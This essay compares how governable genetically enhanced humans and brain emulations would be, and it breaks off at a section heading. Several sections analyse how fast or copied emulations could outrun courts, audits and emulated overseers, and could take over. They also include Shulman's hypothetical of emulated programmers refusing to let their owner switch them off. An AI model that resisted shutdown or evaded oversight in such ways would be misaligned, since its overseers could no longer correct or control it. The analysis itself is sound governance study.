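# Are biologically enhanced humans easier to govern than brain emulations?

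## The two kinds of mind and what it means to govern them

Biological enhancement and brain emulation are two proposed ways of producing human minds more capable than any alive today. Enhancement raises a biological person's intelligence, chiefly by selecting or editing genes before birth. An emulation, also called an "upload" or "em", is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Some people who fear artificial intelligence want much more capable human minds to exist before anyone builds an AI that surpasses people, and some of them prefer enhancement to emulation, partly because they think enhanced people would be easier to control. An enhanced person still has one body, one lifespan and an ordinary thinking speed, so courts, elections, police and colleagues can go on checking that person. A program can run fast,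 and whoever holds the file can copy it.

### Running a brain as a program

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) breaks emulation into three steps: scanning a particular human's brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. Researchers have tried a rough version of these steps on the fruit fly, and their attempts show where the difficulty lies.

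The scan yields a connectome, a full diagram of which neuron connects to which. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes how it is made. Technicians preserve the brain, set it in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct the mistakes. The map of a whole adult fly brain, from 2024, has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. It does not record how strong a signal crosses each synapse, or how the synapse changes when the fly learns.

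So the modellers have to guess. In the 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, every neuron obeys the same equation, collecting current until it reaches a threshold, then firing and resetting. Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that the strength of a connection is the number of synapses times a single constant, which Shiu's team found by trial and error. The model is crude, but when its sugar-sensing neurons are switched on, activity spreads to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, which is how a real fly reacts to something sweet. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions but not others.

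In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems attached a model of this kind to a simulated body and announced an upload. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Writing about a later wave of virtual flies in September, Mineault said that "we have not uploaded flies", because most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensation to movement.

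A human emulation is much further off. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. The roadmap in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the first human brain emulation some decades away. According to the expert forecasts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), emulations may never exist, and if they do, they will probably come in the distant future, after AI of general human ability, or both.

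### Choosing and editing genes

A weak form of biological enhancement is already on sale. Couples going through IVF often have several embryos to choose from. A company reads each embryo's genome and computes a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of tiny genetic influences on a trait, and the parents pick which embryo to implant. The Live Science opinion piece *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns that many of the effects in these scores are not biological, because people who are genetically alike also tend to share regions and social circumstances.

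Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, a startup, expects a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the top and bottom embryos in a batch of ten. The more useful figure is the gain from choosing the top embryo over an average one, which is half that, about 7 points. The article also cites a 2019 study in *Cell* that put this gain at about 3 points. It adds that the advertising industry's watchdog has recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can pick out the smartest embryo, though the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine calls this kind of screening unproven and says clinics should not use it.

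Embryo selection can only choose among the embryos a couple has. Editing could in principle add variants that neither parent carries, but US law forbids making babies from edited embryos. The company in NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) is still testing its gene-editing tools on cells in dishes, and it is targeting inherited disease, not intelligence.

The ambition behind the human-first case is much larger. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) wants many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he puts at one person in a trillion. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that is 105 points above average, so even Nucleus's own figure covers only a fifteenth of the distance. By his arithmetic, a genetic score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ correlates with IQ at the square root of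 0.12, or about 0.35. Raising the score by ten standard deviations, through many edits or repeated rounds of selection in the laboratory, should therefore raise IQ by about 3.5 standard deviations, or roughly 50 points. This estimate assumes that small genetic effects keep adding up well outside the range of the people in whom researchers measured them. The method also needs a cell that can grow into a healthy child, and nobody yet knows how to put a heavily altered cell into the right chemical state, which Benson-Tilsen names as the main bottleneck.

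Neither method, then, yields a mind far beyond today's humans. The comparison between them is a comparison of plans.

### Why put humans first

Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* introduces Benson-Tilsen as a co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering. He expects artificial general intelligence to destroy most of what is valuable in the future, and thinks that handling it safely requires solving philosophical problems that the present population cannot solve in the few decades available. He therefore wants to use genetic engineering to produce people who can solve them.

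Eth gives the parallel case for emulation. He compares it with de novo AI, which engineers design and train from scratch instead of copying from a brain. Somebody has to specify such a system's values, and he asks how anyone would define fairness or happiness explicitly. An emulation of a compassionate person would already be compassionate, and psychologists already know something about screening people. Clever, decent emulations would then be the right ones to build de novo AI.

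Eth also reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's objection that de novo AI will end up more powerful than emulations whichever comes first, so getting emulations first means living through two dangerous transitions instead of one. The objection also applies to enhancement, since an enhanced generation would still have de novo AI ahead of it. The strength of the objection depends on how dangerous the earlier transition is. If ordinary institutions can keep control of the new minds, the extra transition adds little danger.

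### Five checks

An agent is governable to the extent that people, using ordinary legal and social checks, can notice what it does, trace the act to it, stop it, punish it and outvote it in time to matter. They can do all five to a finance director who steals from her company.

The yearly audit finds invoices from a supplier that does not exist. Auditing once a year is often enough because one person can forge only so many invoices in that time. Login records and a signature then tie the payments to the finance director, and this attribution works because there is only one of her. The bank freezes the account and the police arrest her, which stops the theft because she was the only person committing it. A court sentences her to four years in prison, and the prospect of such a sentence deters other finance directors because four years is a large part of a working life. If she also sits on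 the board and wants the inquiry dropped, she has one vote in nine and cannot produce five more directors who think exactly as she does.

The definition specifies "in time to matter" because detecting a violation late may not prevent the harm. An audit that uncovers a theft after the company has collapsed is too late to count as governance. Something similar happened in gene editing. China imprisoned He Jiankui for three years after he announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos. Attribution was trivial because he had named himself, and the punishment was real, but the children had already been born. Ordinary people evade these checks all the time, so the claim for enhancement can only be that enhanced humans are easier to govern than emulations.

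### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, it goes:

1. The checks that people rely on work because human agents have bounded speed, number and lifespan.
2. Enhanced humans keep those bounds.
3. Emulations lose them.
4. So enhancement is the safer human-first route.

Premise 3, that emulations lose the bounds, combines several claims. "Thinking speed and the time institutions need to respond" tests the claim about speed, and "Copying, births and the weight of numbers" tests the claim about number. "Loyalty among copies of one person" is also relevant, because a thousand copies are a bigger problem if they act together than if they disagree.

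Premise 1 is that the checks depend on the bounds. "Legal identity, responsibility and punishment" examines whether attribution and punishment could work on an agent without a single body, and "Ageing and death as limits on power" assesses how much mortality currently limits power. There is also an unstated assumption that nothing could replace the old checks once they fail. "Controls that only software allows" tests that assumption.

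Premise 2 looks the safest of the four, at least for speed. Chalmers (2014) wrote in *Mind Uploading* that people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems. He meant this as a drawback of biology, but in the argument for enhancement the same limit is an advantage. Limited speed does not by itself make anyone obey a court, however (see "How enhanced humans could escape checks").

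The premises as they stand show at most that enhanced humans are easier to check than emulations. It does not follow that enhancement is the safer route, because safety also depends on what happens during the decades enhancement takes. The section "What the slow route requires of everyone else" discusses that period.

### Where the argument came from

Early writers compared emulation with AI and usually judged emulation favorably. Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer route to general AI. One of her own reasons concerned governance. She argued that because psychologists already understand people, it would be possible to choose whom to emulate, and to design institutions with the right incentives, before the technology arrived. She developed the case in a talk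 on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which MIRI (2014), the AI-risk research institute where both had been on the staff, dates to 2011. There she described emulations as "a relatively known quantity", though she did not expect a world with emulations to stay the same for long.

Most of the worries come from Shulman, who presented them at an Oxford seminar in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and in a paper that year, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010). In the paper, he argued that emulations might soon outnumber humans because they would be cheap to copy and able to run fast, and that related copies might form groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for the whole. He doubted that a state could enforce rules on emulations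 without emulated police officers. A country that did enforce strict rules could also fall behind one that did not.

Eth was later more optimistic. He thinks humanity could probably stop a dangerous emulation, partly because billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world. These worries undercut that reason, which relies on the outvoting check and is reassuring only about one emulation or a few.

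Benson-Tilsen's overview compares emulation with genetic methods. It credits emulation with several advantages, including faster processing, more scalable hardware and the ability to fork a running process. It objects that partial success could itself be a large and dangerous step towards general AI, and that emulations, unlike most of the alternatives, "wouldn't be hardware-bound (skull-size bound)". He also expects emulations' values to drift more. The deeper brain structures that carry much of what a person cares about are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model, and engineers would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. Emulation also has to build a working mind before it can improve one, while genetic methods modify a normal human brain.

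That list does not include courts or elections, but the governability argument starts from the remark about skulls. A skull limits how large a mind can grow, and a mind that needs its own skull cannot multiply overnight. The point about drifting values is a different objection, about emulations that come out wrong, and a badly wrong emulation is closer to de novo AI than to the person who was scanned. Governability is a separate reason to prefer enhancement only if enhanced humans are easier to govern than faithful emulations of decent people.

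The most recent exchange, from 2025 and 2026, compares enhanced humans with AI rather than with emulations. Beren Millidge argued in an essay that a future of biological enhancement is scarier than an AI future, in part because people have far less control over human minds than over today's AI systems. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply by the LessWrong author kh, argues that new humans would stay expensive to create. It also argues that enhancement would progress slowly compared with human thought, so a government working at human speed could legislate for it. It adds that enhanced people would grow up in different families, schools and countries, and would have no single owner.

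The first two also apply to emulations, because they depend on the difference between a body and a program. The point about scattered upbringings applies only in part, since emulations of different people had different childhoods but copies of one person share the same one. kh also lists that humans have roughly human values, and that voters and politicians have good intuitions about what people are like. These are reasons to prefer enhanced humans to AI, but not to emulations, because a faithful emulation starts out with human values too. Salamon had used much the same considerations in favour of emulation. kh also observes that all humans need about the same air, food and temperature, so it is hard for the cleverest of them to ruin the environment for the rest without ruining it for themselves. That safeguard is missing with emulations, because a program that can run on any computer does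 not need those conditions.

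## Thinking speed and the time institutions need to respond

Every check takes time to work. Let R be the calendar time between when anyone could first notice an offence and when somebody stops it. Let s be an emulation's speed ratio, the subjective time it experiences divided by calendar time. The emulation then has s × R of subjective time to plan. For a biological human, s is about 1, so the time to plan is about R.

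At a speed ratio of 1,000, the ten minutes between an alarm and a guard's arrival become 10,000 minutes, or about a week, for the emulation. If a court order takes three months, the emulation has 250 years before it is issued. The table shows the same calculation for four checks, using round response times for illustration. The table's slowest speed, 1/65, is roughly what a human-scale brain simulation achieved in 2023.

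| Check | s = 1/65 | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard answers an alarm | 9 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 7 days |
| Bank freezes an account | 22 minutes | 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| Court issues an order | 1.4 days | 3 months | 2.5 years | 250 years |
| Auditor makes a yearly visit | 5.6 days | 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years |

An enhanced human stays at s = 1 however well she thinks. She may use ten minutes better than an ordinary thief would, by seeing an exit he would miss, but she still has only ten minutes to think.

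Fast thinking helps a criminal more after the crime than before it. A human embezzler can plan for ten years before she takes any money, because no one is checking yet. But if an auditor arrives early or a colleague talks, she may have only one night, perhaps twelve hours, to invent a story that fits the documents. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those twelve hours as 500 days, so it could keep planning carefully after its first plan failed.

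In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting an economy run by emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects brains to grow inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones. An emulation that ran at full speed while it waited for the three-month order could use up most of its working life. It would do better to slow down when little is happening, which Hanson thinks it could do by changing hardware.

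### The trade-off between speed and copies

Running an emulation faster takes more computing. If the cost is proportional to the speed, then:

number of copies × speed ratio = total computing power ÷ computing power of one real-time emulation

Suppose a company owns enough computers to run 1,000 emulations at human speed. It could instead run ten at 100 times human speed, or one at 1,000 times. Each choice yields 1,000 subjective years of thought per calendar year. The single fast emulation can use that time for one long chain of reasoning in which each step builds on the last, which is what someone needs when trying to finish something before a court order arrives. A thousand emulations at human speed have only three months each before the order arrives, so having more of them helps only with work that can be divided into parts. A legal limit on the company's hardware would cap the total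 amount of thinking, but the company could still choose between fewer, faster emulations and more, slower ones (see "Controls that only software allows").

The cost of running a brain emulation is roughly proportional to its speed because a brain consists of billions of slow cells working side by side. A computer can run the emulation faster by using more processors, each simulating fewer cells. According to *The Age of Em*, cost probably stays proportional to speed from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster.

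The cost of running an emulation stops falling in proportion to its speed when the emulation is very slow. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that memory eventually becomes the main cost, and from then on halving the speed saves almost nothing. Hanson estimates there that this happens somewhere below a millionth of human speed, so it matters little to a court. On present machines, though, it could happen much closer to human speed. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips, ahead of raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains. If one emulation fills a machine's memory, the machine cannot hold two, however slowly they run.

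### How fast the first emulations would be

The figure of 1,000 comes from Hanson's chapter *Variations*, in which the first emulations run near human speed and most soon move to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times that (250 to 4,000 times). In *Scales*, he puts the ceiling much higher. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest known circuits switch about ten billion times faster. If a program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 circuit cycles, an emulation could run a million times faster than a brain, provided that energy and cooling were cheap enough.

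Very fast emulations would also have trouble interacting over long distances. Hanson estimates that two emulations running at 1,000 times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their hardware is within 15 kilometres, because over longer distances the signal delay exceeds their reaction time. The same calculation gives a limit of 15 metres at a million times human speed. He expects typical speeds to fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. All of this describes the competitive, lightly regulated economy that Hanson assumes from the start, in which emulations are cheap to make.

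Measured speeds are far below these. In *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), Lu, Zeng and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion synapses. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about seven times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about thirty times. The run used 14,012 graphics processors, according to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). Among the earlier large simulations that Lu and colleagues surveyed, only models of the cerebellum with about a billion neurons or fewer ran faster than real time.

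Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have since more than doubled the number of synapses, to 100 trillion, in *CerebroSim*, using 11.2 million processor cores of a Chinese supercomputer. Their model generates its connections at random to match the broad wiring seen in brain scans, so it is not an emulation of any person. The connections never change, because biologists know too little about how synapses change across a whole brain.

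The first brain emulations might not reach even human speed. Zanichelli and colleagues think real-time emulation of a human brain may be feasible before very long, though at first it would probably need a large computing cluster. The estimates they cite for the computing power required range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Programs that update a synapse only when a signal arrives could reduce the requirement by a few orders of magnitude.

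The scenarios with detailed cost estimates leave out long-term changes in synapses, so those emulations could not form new memories. An emulation that cannot remember its own plans would not benefit from an extra week to think, let alone 250 years. Emulations that can form memories, the kind that would worry a court, would therefore cost more than the ones in these estimates.

If the first real-time emulation fills one of the world's largest clusters, the budget relation implies that running it at 1,000 times human speed would take a thousand such clusters, and even those might not be enough. Most simulations update every neuron about once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so at that speed each update has to finish in 0.1 microseconds. On the supercomputer that Feng and colleagues used, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop, and adding clusters does not shorten that time.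 This is not a strict limit, because signals in a brain also take time to travel, and Feng and colleagues' program uses those delays to send many messages early. Still, with computers of today's kind, it is easier to use extra machines to run more emulations than to run faster ones.

Better hardware would change this, and how quickly depends on which component is the bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while the bandwidth of links between chips has grown 1.4-fold in the same time. If those trends continued, speeding up from human speed to 1,000 times that would take about 13 years where processing is the limit and about 41 years where the links are. Either period would give legislatures time to respond.

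That grace period exists only if hardware is the last obstacle. Salamon listed hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience (turning a scan into a working model) as the three inputs to emulation. She thought the third was the most likely bottleneck. If she is right, plenty of fast computers would already exist when somebody solved the last scientific problem, and emulations could become fast almost as soon as they became possible. The Asimov Press roadmap puts the first human emulation decades away, so hardware has a long time to get ahead. The case for worrying about speed depends heavily on which input is ready last, and nobody can settle that now.

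### Work that waits on the physical world

Thinking faster shortens only the part of a project that consists of thinking. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the original project is thinking and the rest is waiting, then speeding up the thinking by a factor of s makes the whole project faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

A ten-month project might involve eight months of thinking and two months of waiting for deliveries, laboratory cultures or other people. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would do the thinking in about six hours. It would still have to wait two months, so it would finish the project about five times faster than a human, and no further increase in thinking speed could make it more than five times faster. If 99% of the project were thinking, the same emulation would finish it 91 times faster.

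Harmful projects differ greatly in how much of their time is spent waiting rather than thinking. Looking for security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them is nearly all thinking, and so is forging a consistent set of accounts once the forger has access to the records. Making a biological weapon takes longer because cultures grow at their own rate and somebody has to obtain equipment and handle the material. Winning an election takes even longer because the candidate must persuade people who think at human speed and vote on a fixed date.

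Hanson similarly says that transport would seem very slow to emulations running at 1,000 times human speed. A one-hour drive would last about six subjective weeks. In a human-sized robot, such an emulation would spend most of its time waiting for its arm to move. Hanson calculates that a body it could control naturally would be about a millimetre tall.

Emulations would have to wait even when doing software work. Salamon observes that faster computers would speed up emulations along with other programs, so those programs would not seem any faster to them. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a three-month training run for an AI system would seem to take 250 years. She counts this as a safety advantage because emulated researchers could keep better track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

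It also weakens another of her arguments. She compared an arms race to the development of the atomic bomb, where the United States was four years ahead of the next country, and said that a lead of that length would give fast emulations 4,000 years to design safety measures. They would have 4,000 years to think but only four years to run experiments, so safety work that depends on long training runs would gain much less than her figure implies.

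The waiting is also when ordinary checks work best. During the two months of waiting in the ten-month project, the emulation has to order goods, pay suppliers and deal with people, and every payment leaves a record that an auditor can read at ordinary speed. A clever emulation would try to reduce this exposure, perhaps by spending a subjective century on a design that needs one delivery instead of ten. The 80% in the example applies to one plan, and an emulation with plenty of time to think can look for another with less waiting.

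The physical world might speed up too. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double in size every few weeks, because its factories could make new workers as quickly as they make other equipment. Human institutions would then get much less protection from Amdahl's law than in the early years, when emulations still depended on human suppliers and customers. In those early years, speed would make emulations much harder to govern mainly when they commit crimes that need little besides a computer.

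### Human legislators and emulated overseers

kh's point that legislators could keep pace with enhancement, made in a comparison with AI, concerns a different kind of speed: how long each step of improvement takes. An enhanced child needs about twenty years to grow up. A parliament elected every four years would therefore sit for five terms between a new method's arrival in the clinics and the first adults it produced. Enhanced researchers could not hurry this much, since they would have to wait for the children too.

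By contrast, the owner of an emulation could make it ten times faster within one parliamentary session by moving it to better hardware. If a bill to regulate it took two years to pass, an emulation already running at 1,000 times human speed would have 2,000 subjective years to look for gaps in the text. kh's claim holds up well here, though legislators might still fail to act if they had twenty years instead of two.

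A state could try to keep up with fast emulations by making its overseers faster, starting with the emulated police that Shulman thought it would probably need. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations, partly because leaders could run faster than everyone else. A judge running at 1,000 times human speed could do three months of deliberation in a little over two hours. But a suspect running at the same speed would still have three months to plan, as a human suspect does now.

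But Amdahl's law also limits how much courts can speed up. If a tenth of a 90-day procedure has to involve biological people, as witnesses or jurors, that part still takes nine days, which the suspect experiences as 25 years. The budget relation applies to the police, so they can do as much thinking as the people they watch only if the state gives them as much computing power.

Emulated overseers would also need someone to check them, and their speed would make this hard, as it did with the suspects. If a minister met the emulated police chief once a week, the chief would live through 19 years between meetings. The minister could ask for a summary, but the police would write it. If the minister suspected something and ordered a three-month inquiry, the police would have 250 years to prepare for it.

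Fast overseers could check one another, with emulated courts and auditors watching the emulated police. Human governments divide power this way, and it might work here if the overseers were independent, which is doubtful if they are all copies of one person (see "Loyalty among copies of one person"). Biological voters would still depend on institutions whose daily work they could not follow. An enhanced police chief might be clever enough to worry her minister, but both would have the same week to think between weekly meetings.

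## Copying, births and the weight of numbers

An enhanced human takes about twenty years to grow up, whereas a new emulation starts as a trained adult. Somebody copies a saved file onto empty hardware, and Hanson describes the copy as having exactly the original's memories and mental habits until its own experiences begin to change it. With enough computers, one person's childhood and education can therefore produce ten thousand emulated accountants, while ten thousand enhanced accountants would each need their own.

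### Ten million births or ten million copies

Enhancement could still produce people in large numbers. In the essay that kh answered, Millidge made a very rough estimate. He took $100,000 as the cost of producing one enhanced child, about what IVF with a surrogate costs now, and $1 trillion as the yearly budget, which is the scale of spending on AI data centres. Then:

$1 trillion ÷ $100,000 = 10 million births a year

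He estimates that this is about as many babies as are born in China each year. He was comparing enhanced humans with AI, but this calculation concerns only the humans, so it also applies to the comparison with brain emulations.

The estimate assumes several technologies that nobody has in usable form. Laboratories would have to grow eggs and sperm from other cells, because women cannot supply enough eggs for selection on this scale. Millidge notes that researchers have managed this in mice but not in humans. Artificial wombs would have to replace pregnancy, and he knows of no animal that has developed in one from fertilisation to birth. The programme would also need much larger studies linking genes to traits, a way to make many edits in one embryo without errors, and cheap, very accurate embryo sequencing, which is the closest of these technologies to being ready.

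The price also leaves out the cost of raising the children. If the programme had to pay, say, $15,000 a year for each child's food, housing and school until the age of twenty, each adult would cost $400,000 and the same trillion dollars would produce 2.5 million a year. Even at ten million births a year, the first enhanced adults would appear after twenty years and $20 trillion. Ten years later there would be about 100 million of them, a little over 1% of the world's population. Millidge expects them to put their earnings into further births, so the programme could grow, but each round of growth would have to wait for the new children to grow up.

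What ten million copies would cost depends on how much computing one emulation needs, and the estimates start at 10^15 operations per second and go far higher. A leading AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second and costs about $30,000. With those round figures, the bottom of the range looks like this:

| Operations per second for one copy | Chips per copy | Chips for 10 million copies | Cost of the chips |
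|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | 10 million | $300 billion |
| 10^16 | 10 | 100 million | $3 trillion |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 10 billion | $300 trillion |

Emulation is far cheaper than enhancement if each copy needs only one chip. Ten million copies of trained adults would then cost less than a third of one year's budget for enhanced babies. If each copy needs ten chips, it costs three times as much as an enhanced birth, and at a thousand chips nobody could afford ten million copies.

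One chip per copy is also too optimistic for present hardware, because a chip has too little memory. At one byte per synapse, the human-scale simulation by Lu and colleagues would fill about 48 terabytes. A leading chip holds around a quarter of a terabyte, so one copy would need about 190 chips, costing nearly $6 million. Even on the generous assumption that speed rises in proportion to the number of processors, the simulation would have needed about 911,000 of them to reach human speed, 65 times as many as it actually used. If processing power keeps growing at its recent rate, a copy would fit on one processor after 25 years, or after about 82 if the limit is the links between chips, which are improving more slowly.

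The earliest emulations might therefore be scarcer than enhanced children, but their numbers can grow much faster once hardware is plentiful. Births up to 2050 limit how many enhanced people aged twenty or over there can be in 2070, while the number of emulations can jump in an afternoon if somebody switches a data centre from other work. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime.

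### Wages and the power to refuse

Suppose a computer that runs one emulation at human speed costs $1 an hour to rent and another $1 an hour to power and cool. Hanson expects those two costs to be about equal. An emulated programmer who earns $40 an hour then makes $38 an hour more than she costs to run, so someone will make another copy of her, and rivals will copy their own programmers. Pay drops with each new copy until one more would barely cover its costs. Hanson thinks about 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs, along with about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to push wages down this far. Nearly all wages would then be within about a factor of four of the running cost, which here means $8 an hour or less, and most of the money would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people.

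Wages can keep falling as hardware gets cheaper, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that they may fall below what a human needs to survive. Ten million clever new adults a year would also lower pay in the jobs they took. But an enhanced worker needs as much food and housing as anyone else, and a high salary offered in 2050 cannot produce extra twenty-year-olds before 2070.

Econlib (2016) grants Hanson's premise that brain emulations will exist but finds the reasoning in his book not very rigorous. His argument that copying emulations would lower wages is one of the book's more conventional parts, since the price of any product falls when many firms can make it. Its weak point is the assumption that many rivals hold good scans and may copy them freely. Hanson accepts that strong worldwide limits on copying could prevent the fall in wages, though he thinks they would require surveillance that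 is hard to manage.

Emulations' loss of bargaining power matters more for governability than the low pay it causes. Nurses can strike because a hospital cannot train replacements in a week, but a hospital with a saved file of a trained nurse could replace every striker the same morning. Officials who refuse an unlawful order also rely on being hard to replace. Easy copying weakens each emulation and shifts power to whoever controls the files and hardware, so courts and voters may have to worry about owners rather than emulations.

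Biological people would lose the same leverage. Hanson expects them to live comfortably at the margins of the emulation economy. Bostrom was gloomier. In a passage quoted in the reading guide *Superintelligence 18*, he describes a future in which most people are very poor and live on savings or state subsidies. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that people could not count on even investment income, because clever emulations should find a way to take it. The article does not describe a method, but a majority of emulation voters could change the property law on which that income depends.

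A basic income would not solve the problem while copying remained unrestricted. A state that shares $1 trillion among 100 million people pays each of them $10,000 a year. If copying adds 900 million emulations with an equal claim, everyone gets $1,000, which might keep an emulation running but would not feed a human. This is why Shulman and Bostrom think such a scheme would need either unequal treatment or limits on reproduction.

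### Officers and suspects

In a hypothetical city of a million people with 3,000 police officers, where the police are investigating one resident in a thousand, there are three officers for each suspect. If nine million emulations started running in the city's data centres, and were no more likely to commit crimes than other residents, there would be 10,000 suspects and less than a third of an officer for each. If the nine million new residents were born instead, the city would have about two decades to hire more police before the children grew up.

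Copying can also restore the ratio of police to population. If the state has an emulation of one good detective, it can make 27,000 copies of her within hours, and they need only 0.3% as much computing power as the nine million newcomers. Growth in numbers alone therefore does not overwhelm the police if the state has the hardware and is willing to give emulations police powers.

A conspiracy of copies is harder to deal with than a large population of strangers. A human criminal who needs 500 accomplices has to recruit them, and anyone he approaches may go to the police. An emulation can copy itself 500 times without approaching anyone, so the police lose the tip-offs that recruitment produces, although the copies may fall out later (see "Loyalty among copies of one person"). Arresting one copy also stops very little if another is running on a server abroad.

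### The 2008 debate about a sudden takeover

In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued on a blog about whether one AI project could improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Shulman and James Miller wrote guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchanges, several of which concern emulations. Hanson expected no takeover. He could not imagine many different ways of building an emulation, so he expected rivals to copy whatever worked soon afterward, and he doubted the lead project could be much more than a year ahead. Its owners would want revenue, customers might need years to accept the product, and information would leak throughout. At most, he thought, a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain once did.

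Shulman replied that a project which can run its own engineers for less than a salary no longer needs to hire anyone. A billion-dollar project might employ thousands of people of mixed ability. If a government gave it a large share of the nation's server farms, it could run millions of copies of the best ones. He described the feedback with three quantities. Let K be the project's knowledge, counted in researcher-years, h its hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then:

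yearly growth of K = h × e

Research makes emulations cheaper to run, so e rises with K. If e rises in proportion to K, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware cuts the interval to a tenth, for example from ten months to one. If e rises only with the square root of K, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If it rises with the square of K, each doubling takes half as long as the last, until something else limits growth.

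Nobody knows which of these is closest, but e must have an upper limit, because emulating a brain requires computing some minimum number of signals. Hanson expected engineers to find efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude fairly easily. Yudkowsky was sceptical because he thought that anyone who understood an emulation well enough to run it on a thousandth of the computing power, without driving it insane, could also upgrade it, and by then the population would no longer consist of ordinary human minds.

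Hanson's main objection was that a firm that sets its emulations to work on research gives up the rent they could earn elsewhere, so its researchers are not really cheap, and that other people with money can invest in research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its emulations wholesale while everyone else pays retail. Hanson's point is sound once emulations are on the market, because a rival can then rent equally good engineers, but until then a rival can hire only humans, however much money it has.

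So much depends on what the leading emulation project can do while its design is still secret. Hanson allowed it about a year, and Shulman asked him to consider a government project with a lead of only six months. In a year, the leader could run many copies if server farms were ready for them, but far fewer if each copy needed a new supercomputer. An enhancement programme with the same lead would have one more year of births than its rivals.

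Miller thought the first emulations would be very expensive. He expected somebody to build one for the prestige as soon as it was barely possible, even at a loss. A group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion worth of machines for a thousand off-peak hours, and the resulting emulation might take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Nobody could make a million emulations like that. But everybody would expect the price to fall, which would give the world some warning. Miller feared that governments would respond by spending trillions on a race and taking chances with safety.

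In another exchange, about the low wages, Shulman imagined a Google server farm housing millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in one programming language. A new language replaces it, copies of Bob do the work more cheaply, and the Alices can no longer pay for their hardware. Shulman doubted that the Alices would let Google switch them off. He thought owners would keep their property in such a world only if somebody could reliably make copies obey, and that whoever could do this could also use obedient copies to take over the world.

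Hanson answered that poor societies have often accepted early death and enormous inequality. He also listed precautions, such as hardware that disables an emulation due for eviction, gradual replacement, and using separate machines for copies that will become obsolete at the same time. Shulman's inference is too strong, because preventing a revolt by scattered tenants takes less control than conquering the world. But Hanson's precautions would have to work repeatedly against most of the population, and he defended them by saying he would bet on something working.

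### Chips and electricity

If each emulation ran on one chip drawing about a kilowatt, ten million emulations would draw 10 gigawatts, the output of roughly ten large nuclear reactors. If each needed 190 chips, the number its memory would now require, they would draw 1.9 terawatts, more than half of the world's electricity generation. Utilities and chip makers would need years to build the power plants and factories for this. While each copy needs this much hardware and power, a state could keep a rough count by tracking who buys chips and electricity.

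The physical limits weaken as hardware improves. Hanson expects emulations eventually to run on circuits that waste very little heat, using much less energy than a human brain at the same speed. Even at a brain's 20 watts or so, a thousand copies would draw only about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers, so an inspector could not identify them from an electricity bill. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that society would have to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Their propositions are tentative, but it is hard to see how any rule about the number of emulations could work without similar oversight.

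### Votes for persons or for copies

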